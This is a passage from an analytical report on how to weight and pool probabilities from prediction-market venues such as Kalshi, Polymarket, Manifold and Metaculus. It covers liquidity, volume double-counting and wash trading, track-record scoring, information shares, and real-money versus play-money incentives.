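Tetlock also found that prices in liquid markets were closer to 50%, and so less informative. This could be because traders withdraw their offers when they expect news, which would make a market illiquid just before its price becomes more informative. To rule this out, he used changes in liquidity that came from unrelated events on the same exchange. For example, a busy day for basketball may bring traders to a baseball contract without revealing anything about the baseball game. Greater liquidity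 still led to less informative prices in four of six tests, and there was no significant effect in the other two. In a typical case, a financial contract priced at 75 with a two-point spread would have been at 83 if the market had been less liquid, with a four-point spread.

Some traders may post offers without considering what others might know. When news arrives, better-informed traders accept those offers, and the price doesn't move until the offers run out. A deep order book can therefore slow a justified price change as well as a manipulative one.

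Tetlock left out contracts with less than $100 of volume or depth, or with a spread of more than 10 points, so his results don't cover the thinnest markets. His contracts also lasted only a day. The price of a neglected contract on AGI in 2030 can drift for years, and having to lock up money discourages traders from correcting it.

Bellwether tested the same relationship in about 3,000 resolved contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi. Contracts with narrower spreads were not systematically more accurate, and depth had even less predictive value. The result held across contracts, over time and among contracts at similar prices. Bellwether gives no effect sizes or margins of error, so liquidity may still have a modest benefit.

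Qin and Yang found in *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) that wider spreads went with better forecasts. Across 1,019 resolved Polymarket contracts, a spread estimate one cent higher went with a Brier score about 0.04 lower, which is a large difference. The number of trades had no effect. Qin and Yang suggest that narrow spreads attract casual traders while specialists dominate niche markets, but they did not test this directly.

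Their data also suggest that large trades contain little extra information. The first trades of at least $100 in a contract were on the winning side 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for all trades. A VWAP still gives large trades the most weight, even on Kalshi's political contracts, where Le found them less accurate than small ones.

In one recent comparison, busy markets seemed more accurate. In *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) studied 679 resolved contracts from Polymarket's 1,000 largest. They ranked the contracts by volume, number of transactions and number of traders, and compared each contract's price a week before resolution with its outcome. The price was off by more than 25 points in 19 of the 171 busiest contracts (11%) and in 145 of the other 508 (29%).

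This gap may have little to do with liquidity. A 50¢ contract always misses by 50 points, even if 50% was the right probability, so the measure partly reflects how uncertain the events were. The busiest contracts included some on the presidential inauguration, which was hardly uncertain a week ahead. The result also changes when contracts are weighted by dollars traded. Large misses then account for 35% of the money in the busiest group and 27% in the rest, mainly because of the 2024 presidential election.

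These studies all compare different events, but an analyst with two prices for the same event needs to know whether the more liquid market is usually more accurate. Clinton and Huang made one such comparison and found that PredictIt forecast the 2024 election better than Polymarket, which was far more liquid. The evidence justifies excluding a market too thin to have a meaningful price, but not giving a venue ten times the weight because it has ten times the volume.

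### Why volume is hard to compare

Volume can mean the number of contracts traded or the dollars paid for them. The 114.8 billion contracts traded on Kalshi in 30 days cost $25.4 billion, or about 22¢ each. For an AI contract at 5¢, the number of contracts is twenty times the number of dollars.

A single trade can have different dollar values depending on which side is counted. Slivkoff (2025), in *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted*, describes a trader who sold 10,000 YES contracts at 0.9¢ and received $90. One buyer paid $28 for some of them. Polymarket matched the rest with someone selling NO at 99.1¢, cancelled the YES and NO pairs, and paid that seller $6,781. The volume of this 10,000-contract trade is $90 counted from the first trader's side, or about $6,810 counted from the other.

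Polymarket's blockchain records list each trade once for the person who accepted an offer and again for those who had posted offers. Many public dashboards added the two sides together, so a simple $4.13 sale appeared as $8.26 of volume. Slivkoff works for Paradigm, a Kalshi investor, but Qin and Yang found a gap of about the same size. Removing the duplicate records cut their figure for Polymarket's volume from $60.9 billion to $28.6 billion. In a reply carried by MEXC, a Polymarket data specialist said the company's own site counted each contract once, as Kalshi does. An analyst who takes Kalshi's volume from Kalshi and Polymarket's from an old dashboard could therefore give Polymarket twice the weight it should have.

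Some volume is also fake. In a wash trade, the same person or group is on both sides, so volume rises but nobody takes on any risk. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for wash trades on Polymarket in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*. They first scored each account by how consistently it closed its positions before settlement. Because honest traders also do this, the researchers then repeatedly adjusted each account's score towards those of the accounts it traded with. Accounts that consistently closed positions early and traded mostly with each other ended up with high scores, and the researchers classified trades between them as likely wash trades.

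By this estimate, wash trading made up about 25% of Polymarket's volume, measured in contracts, from November 2022 to October 2025. The share was 45% in sports, 17% in elections and 3% in cryptocurrency. The overall share peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% in early October. In election markets, it reached 95% in one week of March 2025. Nobody has a confirmed list of wash trades to check these figures against, and Sirolly and colleagues give no separate figure for AI contracts.

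The wash traders were probably hoping to earn a cryptocurrency token. Polymarket had hinted for years that it would issue one, and companies often give such tokens to their most active users. Its marketing chief confirmed the plan in October 2025, and Fortune (2026) reported in April that the prospect of a token still made Polymarket's volume misleading. Polymarket began charging fees on most categories in early 2026, which makes wash trading more expensive. Qin and Yang found that their measure of wash trading fell afterwards, though they had not validated it against known cases.

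Fees do little to deter wash trading in cheap contracts. At Polymarket's rate for technology contracts, creating 20,000 contracts of false volume at 6¢ costs about $56 and would double venue A's volume in the earlier example. Wash trades can also move a VWAP directly. If the bid is 5¢ and the ask is 15¢, one person with two accounts can trade between them repeatedly at 14¢ and pull the average up.

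A flat 25% cut to Polymarket's volume wouldn't fix this, because the share varies widely over time and between categories. Outsiders can't make the same estimate for Kalshi, because its public trade records don't identify users.

Election Betting Odds stopped weighting exchanges by volume on 2 April 2024 and has weighted them equally since, because its operator was not certain that they all reported volume in the same way. The double-counting discovered in 2025 supports that decision.

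### Logarithmic weights

SimpleFunctions, a prediction-market data service, keeps volume in its formula but greatly reduces its influence. It weights each contract by

log(1 + 24-hour volume) × freshness,

where the freshness term gives older prices less weight. If one contract has a volume of 1,000,000 and another 1,000, the logarithm reduces the ratio between them from 1,000 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

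The next table uses the same invented venues, A at 6% and B at 14%. A's volume is 20,000 contracts, or $1,200, and B's is 5,000 contracts, or $700. The last column shows the result if an analyst mistakenly measures A's volume in contracts and B's in dollars.

| Weights | Both in contracts | Both in dollars | Mixed by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to volume | 7.1% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Logarithm of volume | 9.0% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
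| Equal | 9.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

Logarithmic weights limit the damage from wash trading and mistakes in units, but they can't make up for missing data. In June 2026, SimpleFunctions published a 6% probability for AGI and labeled it an "aggregate", although it came from a single contract on one venue with no volume that day. Since log(1 + 0) is zero, the formula gives that contract a weight of zero, however recent its price.

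### Safeguards

An analyst should first set a minimum depth and exclude any venue below it. No study has identified the right threshold, but Tetlock's limits of $100 in depth and a 10-point spread are a reasonable lower bound, because the evidence that liquidity doesn't improve accuracy only covers markets that meet them. For cheap contracts, it is better to measure the cost of raising the odds by half (from 6% to 8.7%, or from 50% to 60%) than the cost of a 5¢ move. The analyst should set the threshold before looking at the prices, since excluding a venue can change the estimate more than any choice of weights.

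Venues that pass can have equal weights. To give more liquid venues more weight, an analyst can use the logarithm of depth. Depth is harder to fake than volume because other traders can accept the offers, but it can disappear quickly. On Polymarket, 1% of the accounts that post offers provide 84% of the volume on that side of the trades, so a few firms could empty an order book by withdrawing their offers. Averaging several depth readings over a day reduces this problem.

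Capping each venue's weight is also useful. With two venues and a 60% cap, each weight stays between 40% and 60%. In the invented example, this keeps the estimate between 8.5% and 10.1%, regardless of the volume figures. With three or more venues, the analyst can divide any weight above the cap among the other venues in proportion to their weights.

Metaculus has no order book or trading volume, so a formula based on these measures would exclude it however accurate its forecasts were. Its weight has to come from evidence about its accuracy.

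## Weighting venues by track record and by which moves first

An analyst can also weight venues by their past accuracy, which can be measured even at a venue with no order book. It is hard to score the venues fairly and to find enough questions to separate skill from luck.

### Scoring the same questions at the same moments

Suppose that two invented venues have each resolved 100 questions.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall Brier score |
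|---|---|---|---|
| Venue A | 0.04 on 20 questions | 0.20 on 80 questions | 0.168 |
| Venue B | 0.06 on 80 questions | 0.22 on 20 questions | 0.092 |

Venue A is more accurate than Venue B on both kinds of question, but B has a far better overall score because most of its questions were easy.

The same thing happens with real venues. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored exchanges, bookmakers and polling models on the 2024 US elections, where a lower score is better. On state-level presidential contracts, Betfair scored 0.105 and Kalshi 0.041. But Betfair listed only 25 of Kalshi's 56 contracts, mostly in competitive states, and Kalshi scored 0.101 on the same contracts and days. In House races, Polymarket scored 0.229 on the 16 districts it listed and Kalshi scored 0.241 on 24, but the order reversed on Polymarket's 16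 districts, where Kalshi scored 0.223.

A fair comparison therefore uses only questions that both venues listed, with rules similar enough that both must resolve the same way. It also takes both quotes at the same moment, because forecasting an election is easier the night before than a month ahead. One way is to record both quotes on fixed dates, such as the first of each month, average the scores within each question, and then average across questions. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* used questions that a bot had copied from one site to the other, and scored them only for the period when both copies were open. The outcome should come from an official source instead of the final price. Crane and Strumpf used certified election results because some races, such as California's 13th House district, were still undecided when their price data ended.

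Averaging daily scores can also reward mistakes. After the Democratic convention in August 2024, Nate Silver's polling model moved towards Trump for two weeks and then back, because it assumed a rise in Harris's polls that never came. Trump won, so this error improved the model's average score. Sethi, Seager and colleagues, quoted by Gelman (2025) in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, object to daily Brier scores for this reason and propose testing whether a trader who believed the forecast would have made money betting against the market.

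A long series of forecasts for one national election is still a sample of one, as Gelman points out, and this limits both methods. In the last month of the campaign, Polymarket's average price for a Trump victory was 59.5% and Kalshi's was 57.1%. Polymarket had the better Brier score, 0.166 against 0.185. Had Trump lost, those average prices would have scored about 0.354 and 0.326, putting Kalshi ahead. The profit test has the same weakness. Someone who believed Polymarket's prices and traded on Kalshi would have earned 73 cents per dollar, but so would almost anyone who bought Trump contracts at around 57 cents.

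Neither exchange did consistently better in the other contests in Crane and Strumpf's data. They tied at 0.090 in 19 Senate races. Kalshi did better in nine governor races (0.100 to Polymarket's 0.108), and Polymarket did better in the seven battleground states (0.167 to Kalshi's 0.182), where presidential results tend to move together.

### The 93%, 78% and 67% figures

Clinton and Huang (2025) published a widely reported ranking of venues in *Prediction Markets?*, based on more than 2,500 political markets on PredictIt, Kalshi, Polymarket and the Iowa Electronic Markets during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. By their count, 93% of PredictIt's markets, 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's predicted the outcome better than chance.

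*Price as Focal Point* (2026) uses these figures to argue that the busiest exchange is the least accurate. It describes the measure as directional accuracy. A market counts as correct if its price is on the right side of 50%, so a contract that pays out scores the same at 51¢ as at 99¢.

This makes the measure very sensitive to the choice of questions. A perfectly calibrated venue would score 95% if all its contracts traded at 5¢ or 95¢, and 60% if they all traded at 40¢ or 60¢. So two perfectly calibrated venues could score 93% and 67% if contracts at 5¢ or 95¢ made up 94% of one venue's list and 20% of the other's, with the rest at 40¢ or 60¢.

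The venues in the study listed different questions. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), Kalshi and especially Polymarket had many niche markets, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech, and these were the least accurate. Once Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, though PredictIt remained more accurate than both.

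The figures may also cover different times. In the revised abstract of *Prediction Markets?*, PredictIt's 93% is for the eve of the election, while the other two figures are averages across all active political markets. If those averages include earlier prices, PredictIt had an easier test.

When Crane and Strumpf matched contracts and days, PredictIt scored worse than Kalshi (lower is better): 0.219 against 0.185 on the national race, 0.193 against 0.182 on Georgia and Wisconsin, and 0.119 against 0.117 on two Senate races. This is a fairer comparison, but it covers only five contests, three of them about the same presidential election, and Kalshi supplied some of the study's data. Together, the two studies give little reason to weight PredictIt up or down.

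A Kalshi spokesman told DL News for *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* that calibration is the true measure of accuracy and that Kalshi is almost perfectly calibrated. Calibration doesn't penalise a venue for listing uncertain events, but a well-calibrated venue can still be uninformative. Clinton replied that accuracy was not the paper's main point, and that he was more concerned that prices for similar contracts differed between exchanges and that their daily changes were largely unrelated. This matters for pooling because prices on exchanges that respond to the same news should move together.

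### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose that an analyst has matched the questions and wants to know whether one venue is really better. For each question, the analyst subtracts one venue's Brier score from the other's. If these differences have a standard deviation of s and the true average difference is δ, the number of independent questions required is about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s/δ)².

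The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the venues are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ. With s = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the required sample is 28², or 784 questions.

Even a 0.01 difference in Brier score can represent a large error. If one venue always quotes the true probability and another is always off by d, their expected Brier scores differ by d², so a difference of 0.01 means the second venue is off by ten percentage points every time. At a true probability of p, the standard deviation of the score differences is 2d√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.1 when d is ten points and p is 50%. The table applies the same formula to smaller errors and less likely events.

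| Second venue's error | Expected Brier difference | Questions needed at a true probability of 50% | Questions needed at a true probability of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.01 | 784 | 282 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 3,136 | 1,129 |
| 2 points | 0.0004 | 19,600 | 7,056 |

Few questions have matching rules across venues, even counting all subjects. Manifund's *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy* describes a project that had found 43 such questions on Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold. On the Manifold page *Is Polymarket more accurate than Manifold at p<0.05?*, the maker of a site that compares venues reports having scores for a few hundred matched markets. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 0.043 for 43 questions and 0.016 for 300.

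AI questions make up only part of these collections. There are dozens of AI contracts in all, many unresolved, and only about 6% of the events that Gebele and Matthes matched were live on more than one venue at once. If AI contracts overlapped at that rate, 60 of them would provide about four comparisons. There is much more data on elections; Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy*, which scores Polymarket and Kalshi, covers 6,810 election markets.

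The calculation of the required number also assumes that the questions are independent. If 100 AI questions fall into ten groups of ten, each about one company, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 18, independent questions. The person running the Manifold comparison aimed for at least 150 pairs and planned to drop markets with linked outcomes, which would remove many of the political ones. The same rule would remove many AI questions, because a single model release can settle several at once.

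A permutation test suits a small sample because it doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve. If the venues are equally accurate, each question's difference is equally likely to favour either one. The analyst therefore flips the signs of the differences at random thousands of times and counts how often the total is as large as the one in the real data. The test guards against overconfidence but doesn't make up for having few questions.

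### Why estimated weights often lose to equal ones

An analyst could skip the test and simply use the weights that would have worked best on past questions. For two venues, the Brier score of their linear pool is

w·B_A + (1 − w)·B_B − w(1 − w)·G,

where w is the weight on venue A, B_A and B_B are the venues' own Brier scores, and G is the average squared gap between their quotes. The last term is the benefit of averaging. The score is lowest when

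w = ½ + (B_B − B_A)/(2G).

Suppose the venues usually quote five points apart, so G is 0.0025. Each venue gets half the weight if their scores are equal, but A gets all of it if its score is better by just 0.0025.

Chance can easily produce a difference that large. With 50 independent questions priced near 50%, the typical random error in B_B − B_A is about 0.007. Even if the two venues were equally accurate, the formula would give one of them a weight of 100% or more about 72% of the time.

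For decades, economists have repeatedly found that simple averages of forecasts beat more sophisticated combinations, a finding Stock and Watson named the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) recounts that Smith and Wallis later attributed the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. If the best weights are close to equal, knowing them perfectly would bring only a small gain, and the loss from estimation error can easily be larger. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that estimated weights are often further from the best ones than equal weights are.

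The best weights can also change over time. A venue's record from before it introduced trading fees or interest on open positions may be a poor guide to its accuracy now.

Equal weights are not always best, even for equally accurate venues. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, give the exact condition for forecasts whose errors average to zero. Equal weights minimise the variance of the combined error only if every venue has the same total when the variance of its errors is added to their covariances with each other venue's errors. Suppose Kalshi, Polymarket and Metaculus are equally accurate, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two exchanges' errors and 0.5 between each exchange's and Metaculus's. The best weights are then 26% for each exchange and 47% for Metaculus, because Metaculus adds more independent information. But these weights reduce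 the typical error by only about 1% compared with equal weights, and the analyst would have to know the correlations to calculate them.

Weights must also be very different to change accuracy measurably, as *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues. An analyst therefore can't expect to learn from a short record whether 60–40 weights would have been better than 50–50. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) calls equal performance a plausible default assumption when relative accuracy is uncertain.

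### Shrinking the weights towards equality

An analyst who has some evidence can compromise by shrinking the estimated weights towards equal ones:

wᵢ = λ/N + (1 − λ)·ŵᵢ.

Here ŵᵢ is venue i's estimated weight, N is the number of venues, and λ is between 0 and 1. A λ of 1 gives equal weights, and a λ of 0 leaves the estimates unchanged.

Feng and colleagues estimate the weights on one period, then choose the λ that gives the lowest average squared error in a later period. They tested this on forecasts of US stock returns from 13 predictors. For forecasts one month ahead, the best λ was usually close to 1, and the blend still beat both equal weights and fully estimated weights. Other estimated weights did better for forecasts a year or more ahead. The overall gains shrank when they extended the data to 2024.

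Splitting a few dozen AI questions into two periods would leave too few in either. A simpler rule is to set

λ = n₀/(n₀ + n),

where n is the number of independent matched questions and n₀ is the number at which the analyst would trust the record and the equal weights equally. This resembles a Bayesian method described in *Forecast combinations* (2022), which treats the analyst's prior view as a number of past observations. The choice of n₀ is a judgement, but 784 is a reasonable starting point because it is roughly where a difference of 0.01 becomes detectable.

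The table applies this rule to the AGI quotes of 5% and 13% from June 2026. It assumes that past questions support an 80% weight for the venue quoting 5%.

| Independent matched questions | λ | Weight on the 5% quote | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 8.1% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 51% | 8.0% |
| 300 | 0.72 | 58% | 7.5% |
| 784 | 0.50 | 65% | 7.0% |
| Any number, without shrinkage | 0 | 80% | 6.1% |

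A track record of 40 questions barely changes the estimate. Using the 80% weight without shrinkage would lower the estimate by a quarter, based on evidence that could easily be due to luck.

### Information shares

Researchers can compare venues without waiting for outcomes by checking which venue's price moves first. One event can supply thousands of price changes, so this method works even when few questions have resolved. The usual measure is the information share, which Joel Hasbrouck introduced in 1995 for stocks that trade on several exchanges.

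The method assumes that the venues' prices follow one common price. They can drift apart for a while, but traders eventually bring them back together. A statistical model predicts each venue's next price change from the current gaps between venues and from recent changes. The part of the change it fails to predict is the venue's surprise. A surprise moves the common price permanently if other venues follow it, and is noise if the venue soon returns to the others' level. A venue's information share is the fraction of the variance in the common price's movements that comes from that venue's surprises.

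For example, suppose a one-unit surprise at venue A eventually moves the common price by 0.6 units, and a one-unit surprise at venue B moves it by 0.4. Suppose also that A's surprises have a typical size of 2 units and B's have a typical size of 1. If the surprises are unrelated, their contributions to the variance are (0.6 × 2)² = 1.44 and (0.4 × 1)² = 0.16, so A's information share is 90%.

Prices at different venues often move within the same few minutes, and then researchers cannot tell from the data which venue led. They have to choose an order in which to credit the venues with the shared movement, so they repeat the calculation with different orders and report the range of results or its midpoint.

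In *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, Aktuğ and Torul (2026) applied the method to prices for a Trump victory, recorded every five minutes from January to November 2024. Their data cover three exchanges and six bookmakers. The table shows the midpoints for the exchanges.

| | January–November, six venues | Last month, nine venues |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 47.5% | 43.8% |
| Kalshi | Not yet open | 40.9% |
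| Betfair | 37.1% | 5.7% |

These figures seem to show two leading exchanges in each period, but they are very uncertain. For the last month, the 90% interval for Polymarket's share is 1.3% to 64.8%, and Kalshi's is 0.8% to 41.7%. For the full period, in a version with seven venues, Polymarket's interval is 1.8% to 84.4%. A separate statistical test left Polymarket as the only candidate for leader, which is hard to reconcile with intervals this wide.

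The answer also depends on how often the researchers sample the prices. In the seven-venue version, switching from five-minute to hourly data lowered Polymarket's share from 43% to 12% and raised Betfair's from 28% to 43%. Removing one bookmaker, William Hill, cut Polymarket's five-minute share to 8%.

Polymarket was already using an order book in 2024. Gebele and Matthes report that it stopped using an automated pricing formula in 2022, and Dubach (2026), in *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market*, describes how its order book works. This contradicts Aktuğ and Torul's explanation, which attributes Polymarket's speed to a formula that reprices instantly and Betfair's strength over longer intervals to its deeper order book. Polymarket may still lead over short intervals and Betfair over longer ones, but not for the reason they give.

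Stale prices can also distort the estimated information shares. The bookmaker Everygame changed its price in only 0.1% of the five-minute intervals, yet its information share was 21%. When a stale price catches up, it makes one large jump, which the model can wrongly attribute to new information. Aktuğ and Torul excluded Everygame from their main results for this reason. They also simulated venues that had equal true shares but updated as rarely as the real ones. Stale prices alone raised Betfair's estimated share by 48 percentage points, so even the main results may reflect how often venues update as well as what their traders know.

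The venue that leads may also vary by subject. Dubach reports a comparison by Ng and colleagues in which Polymarket led in politics and entertainment, while Kalshi led in sports and whenever its share of trading was higher. A venue's lead on an election is therefore weak evidence that it would lead on an AI question.

### Moving first and being right

An information share measures how prices change, not whether they are at the right level. Suppose an exchange's prices move before its rivals' on every piece of news, but its log odds are always 0.5 too high. When the true probability is 10%, it quotes 15.5%. Removing this constant error would not change its information share. For much the same reason, Aktuğ and Torul didn't need to remove the bookmakers' profit margins from the odds, even though those margins inflate the implied probabilities.

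The first venue to move can also overreact. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, found that Polymarket's jump after the June 2024 debate between Biden and Trump largely reversed. Clinton and Huang found that in 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, one day's price change tended to reverse the next day. Aktuğ and Torul's main model uses only the previous 85 minutes of price changes, so a jump that every venue follows can still count as information even if they all reverse days later.

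A venue that moves first may also price most events too close to 50%, a bias Le found on average in Polymarket's political contracts. Giving the venue more weight for moving first would add that error to the pooled estimate. Once the slower venues have caught up with the news, any remaining gap comes from something else, such as interest, fees or contract wording, and the analyst can't use information shares to choose between the prices.

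AI contracts rarely trade often enough for the method. Aktuğ and Torul's seven-venue model had 833 parameters for short-run price changes and used 16,460 observations from one of the most heavily traded events in the world. If the median Kalshi contract's 47 trades were spread over six months, the last traded price could change in at most 0.09% of five-minute intervals, less often than Everygame's. Midpoints can change without trades, but a few automated traders adjusting their offers don't necessarily add information. Two AGI contracts with different rules also might not have a common price for the model to estimate.

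A venue's speed is still useful just after news breaks. If OpenAI makes an announcement at 2:00 and one exchange's price has moved by 2:05 while the other has had no new orders, the analyst can leave out the second exchange's stale quote. That exchange should get its normal weight back once its traders have had time to respond.

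## Real money, play money and reputation

Accurate forecasters earn dollars on Kalshi, mana on Manifold and points on Metaculus. The type of reward affects who takes part and how much each person's opinion counts, so the same beliefs can produce a different probability on each platform.

Suppose nine people put the chance of an event at 10%, while a tenth, who believes they have inside information, puts it at 90%. On Metaculus, the median of their forecasts is 10%. On an exchange, the tenth person can keep buying until the price reaches 90% or their money runs out, so the price could end up anywhere between 10% and 90%. This makes the price more accurate if the tenth person is well informed, and less accurate if they are wrong but have a lot of money to bet.

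Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?*, write that real money gives traders a stronger reason to look for information, but play-money markets may weight their opinions better. Traders build up play money by predicting well, while the real money they bet may come from a salary or an inheritance.

A modest balance on Manifold can reflect enthusiasm as much as judgement. According to Manifold's FAQ, users start with 1,000 mana and can buy more. They can also earn up to 25 mana a day, or about 9,000 a year, by betting every day, and another 1,000 for each referral.

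### How Metaculus scores and combines forecasts

On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus's Baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% always scores 0, while 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. Tournaments use the Peer score, which is 100 times the gap between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. If three people enter 80%, 60% and 20% and the event happens, they score about +84, +41 and −124.

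The log score gives people a reason to be precise about unlikely events. Someone who believes 1% but enters 3% loses 1.3 Baseline points on average, while someone who believes 50% but enters 52% loses only 0.1. On an exchange that pays no interest, traders have little reason to correct such small errors on distant questions because doing so ties up their money.

Many AI questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline, and these can resolve early only as YES. If Metaculus averaged scores only up to the resolution date, forecasters could gain by entering a high probability at first and lowering it later. The high forecasts would score well if YES came early, and otherwise the later, lower forecasts would offset their poor scores. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the question's whole planned duration and assigning a score of zero to the time after an early resolution.

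Tournament prizes create a smaller distortion. A forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, or zero if the total is negative. Someone with an even chance of scoring 0 or 20 expects about twice the prize of someone certain to score 10, so taking risks can pay. Metaculus considers the method essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, and it reduces the weight of highly correlated ones. Questions about AI progress are often correlated, so some incentive to exaggerate may remain.

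The Community Prediction gives no extra weight to forecasters with good records. Metaculus used to publish a second number that did, but retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, that number scored 0.107 and the Community Prediction scored 0.108, so the extra weighting made little difference. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens, to keep the first forecasts from influencing later ones, and excludes bots from it by default.

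### What Manifold's loans do to the interest correction

Unlike Metaculus forecasters, Manifold users tie up capital, but Manifold lends some of it back. Each day, every user can claim a free loan worth 1–3% of the value of their positions, depending on their membership. They repay the loan when the market resolves.

*Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that these loans barely help. In its example, someone who values mana 1% less for each day of waiting makes a fair bet of 100 mana that resolves in a week. The wait costs this person 6.8 mana without loans and 6.6 with loans.

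Loans help long bets far more. If Manifold returns 1% of the remaining stake each day, the trader has 97% of it back within a year. For someone who could earn 4% a year elsewhere, I calculate that loans cut the cost of a three-year wait on a 100-mana bet from 11.1 mana to 1.1.

That calculation assumes the trader can keep borrowing. Manifold limits a user's total loans to 100% of their equity (the value of their positions minus loans), or up to 300% for paying members, and loans on any one market to 5%. In the comments on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), a user with 126,000 mana in loans said they had found a three-year market with an expected return above 5% but had nothing left to invest. Another user argued that the limit on total loans pushes people towards short-term markets.

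For traders who have reached the limit on free loans, the interest rate on a margin loan is a rough guide to the value of mana now over mana later. The rate is 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year, and only paying members can get these loans. At that rate, a 13% price one year from resolution gives a no-trade band of 3.4% to 14.4%, compared with 9.5% to 13.5% at a 4% rate. A trader with plenty of free loans left has almost no band. Since nobody outside Manifold knows which kind of trader sets the price of an AI question, the analyst should leave the price uncorrected and show the wider band as a sensitivity check.

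Manifold tried paying 5% annual interest on positions in January 2026 but soon withdrew it, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the payments. *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) points out that even with interest, the best traders give up expected profits from other bets when they tie up mana.

### Real money against play money

Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran the play-money site NewsFutures, recalls in Jewish World Review that the 2004 study began when he challenged the economist Justin Wolfers to bet a bottle of wine that real-money markets were more accurate. They compared NewsFutures with the real-money exchange TradeSports on 208 American football games from September to December 2003, using the last trade before noon on each game day.

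The two sites tied, each with a Brier score of 0.219. Teams that TradeSports favoured had an average price of 65.1 and won 65.9% of their games, while those that NewsFutures favoured had an average price of 65.6 and won 66.8%. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest with 1,947 people, where NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th after 14 weeks.

Both sites priced the same 208 games, usually within a few points of each other, so comparing them is more informative than if they had covered different games. A real difference of 0.01 in Brier score would very probably have shown up. But football is an easy test for play money. Fans follow the teams for free, so the market doesn't need to pay anyone to do research, and the games finished within hours, so lockup didn't matter. NewsFutures also let its richest traders bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars.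 The tie is therefore weak evidence that play money would match real money on a question such as whether an AI lab will meet a target in 2028, where finding useful information takes work.

### Markets against polled forecasts

The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency, ran the largest experiments on markets and polls. Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams. The participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons.

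The market beat the simple average of the stated probabilities. But team forecasts beat the market after an algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Pavel Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10–20%. He suggests that markets did worse partly because traders must judge how much better informed they are than others, which people do badly.

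Neither result applies directly to Metaculus, because its Community Prediction has only the first of the winning algorithm's three features. The results also don't apply directly to Kalshi or Polymarket, because the experimental market used play money. Atanasov acknowledges that strong financial incentives and thousands of traders might have helped the market.

The market in that experiment was an order book, like those on Kalshi and Polymarket. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared an order book with an automated market maker. They randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to one or the other and gave both groups the same 147 questions. The automated market maker had a Brier score of 0.211 and the order book 0.245, on a scale from 0 to 2 that gives scores twice as large as the usual scale.

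The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in a question's life. The link with the number of traders was weak (correlation 0.17), but it fits the theory that order books work poorly when few people post offers. Most AI contracts are thinly traded, so Manifold may have an advantage over an equally quiet exchange contract because of its automated market maker, not because it uses play money.

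Atanasov and colleagues then compared the automated market maker with team polls on 136 questions. They ran each method with a large ordinary crowd and with a small elite crowd whose members had ranked in the top 2% in an earlier season. The table shows the Brier scores on the same 0-to-2 scale.

| | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
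| Team polls, combined by algorithm | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |
| Team polls, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |

The difference between the market and the algorithm was not statistically significant. The elite crowds were clearly better than the ordinary ones, and even a simple average of elite forecasts beat the ordinary crowd's best result. Part of the remaining gap between the elite market and the elite polls arose because the algorithm extremized only the polls. Extremizing the market prices by a factor of 1.32, the best for the previous season, improved the elite market's score from 0.173 to 0.161.

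So who forecasts a question probably matters more than whether they bet or state probabilities, but venues rarely show how skilled the forecasters on a particular AI question are.

The same data suggest that markets may not reliably give the best forecasters the most influence. Among ordinary participants, the correlation between rankings in consecutive seasons was 0.38 in the polls but only 0.20 in the markets. One large bet can largely determine a trader's results for the season, so wealth in a market reflects luck as well as skill.

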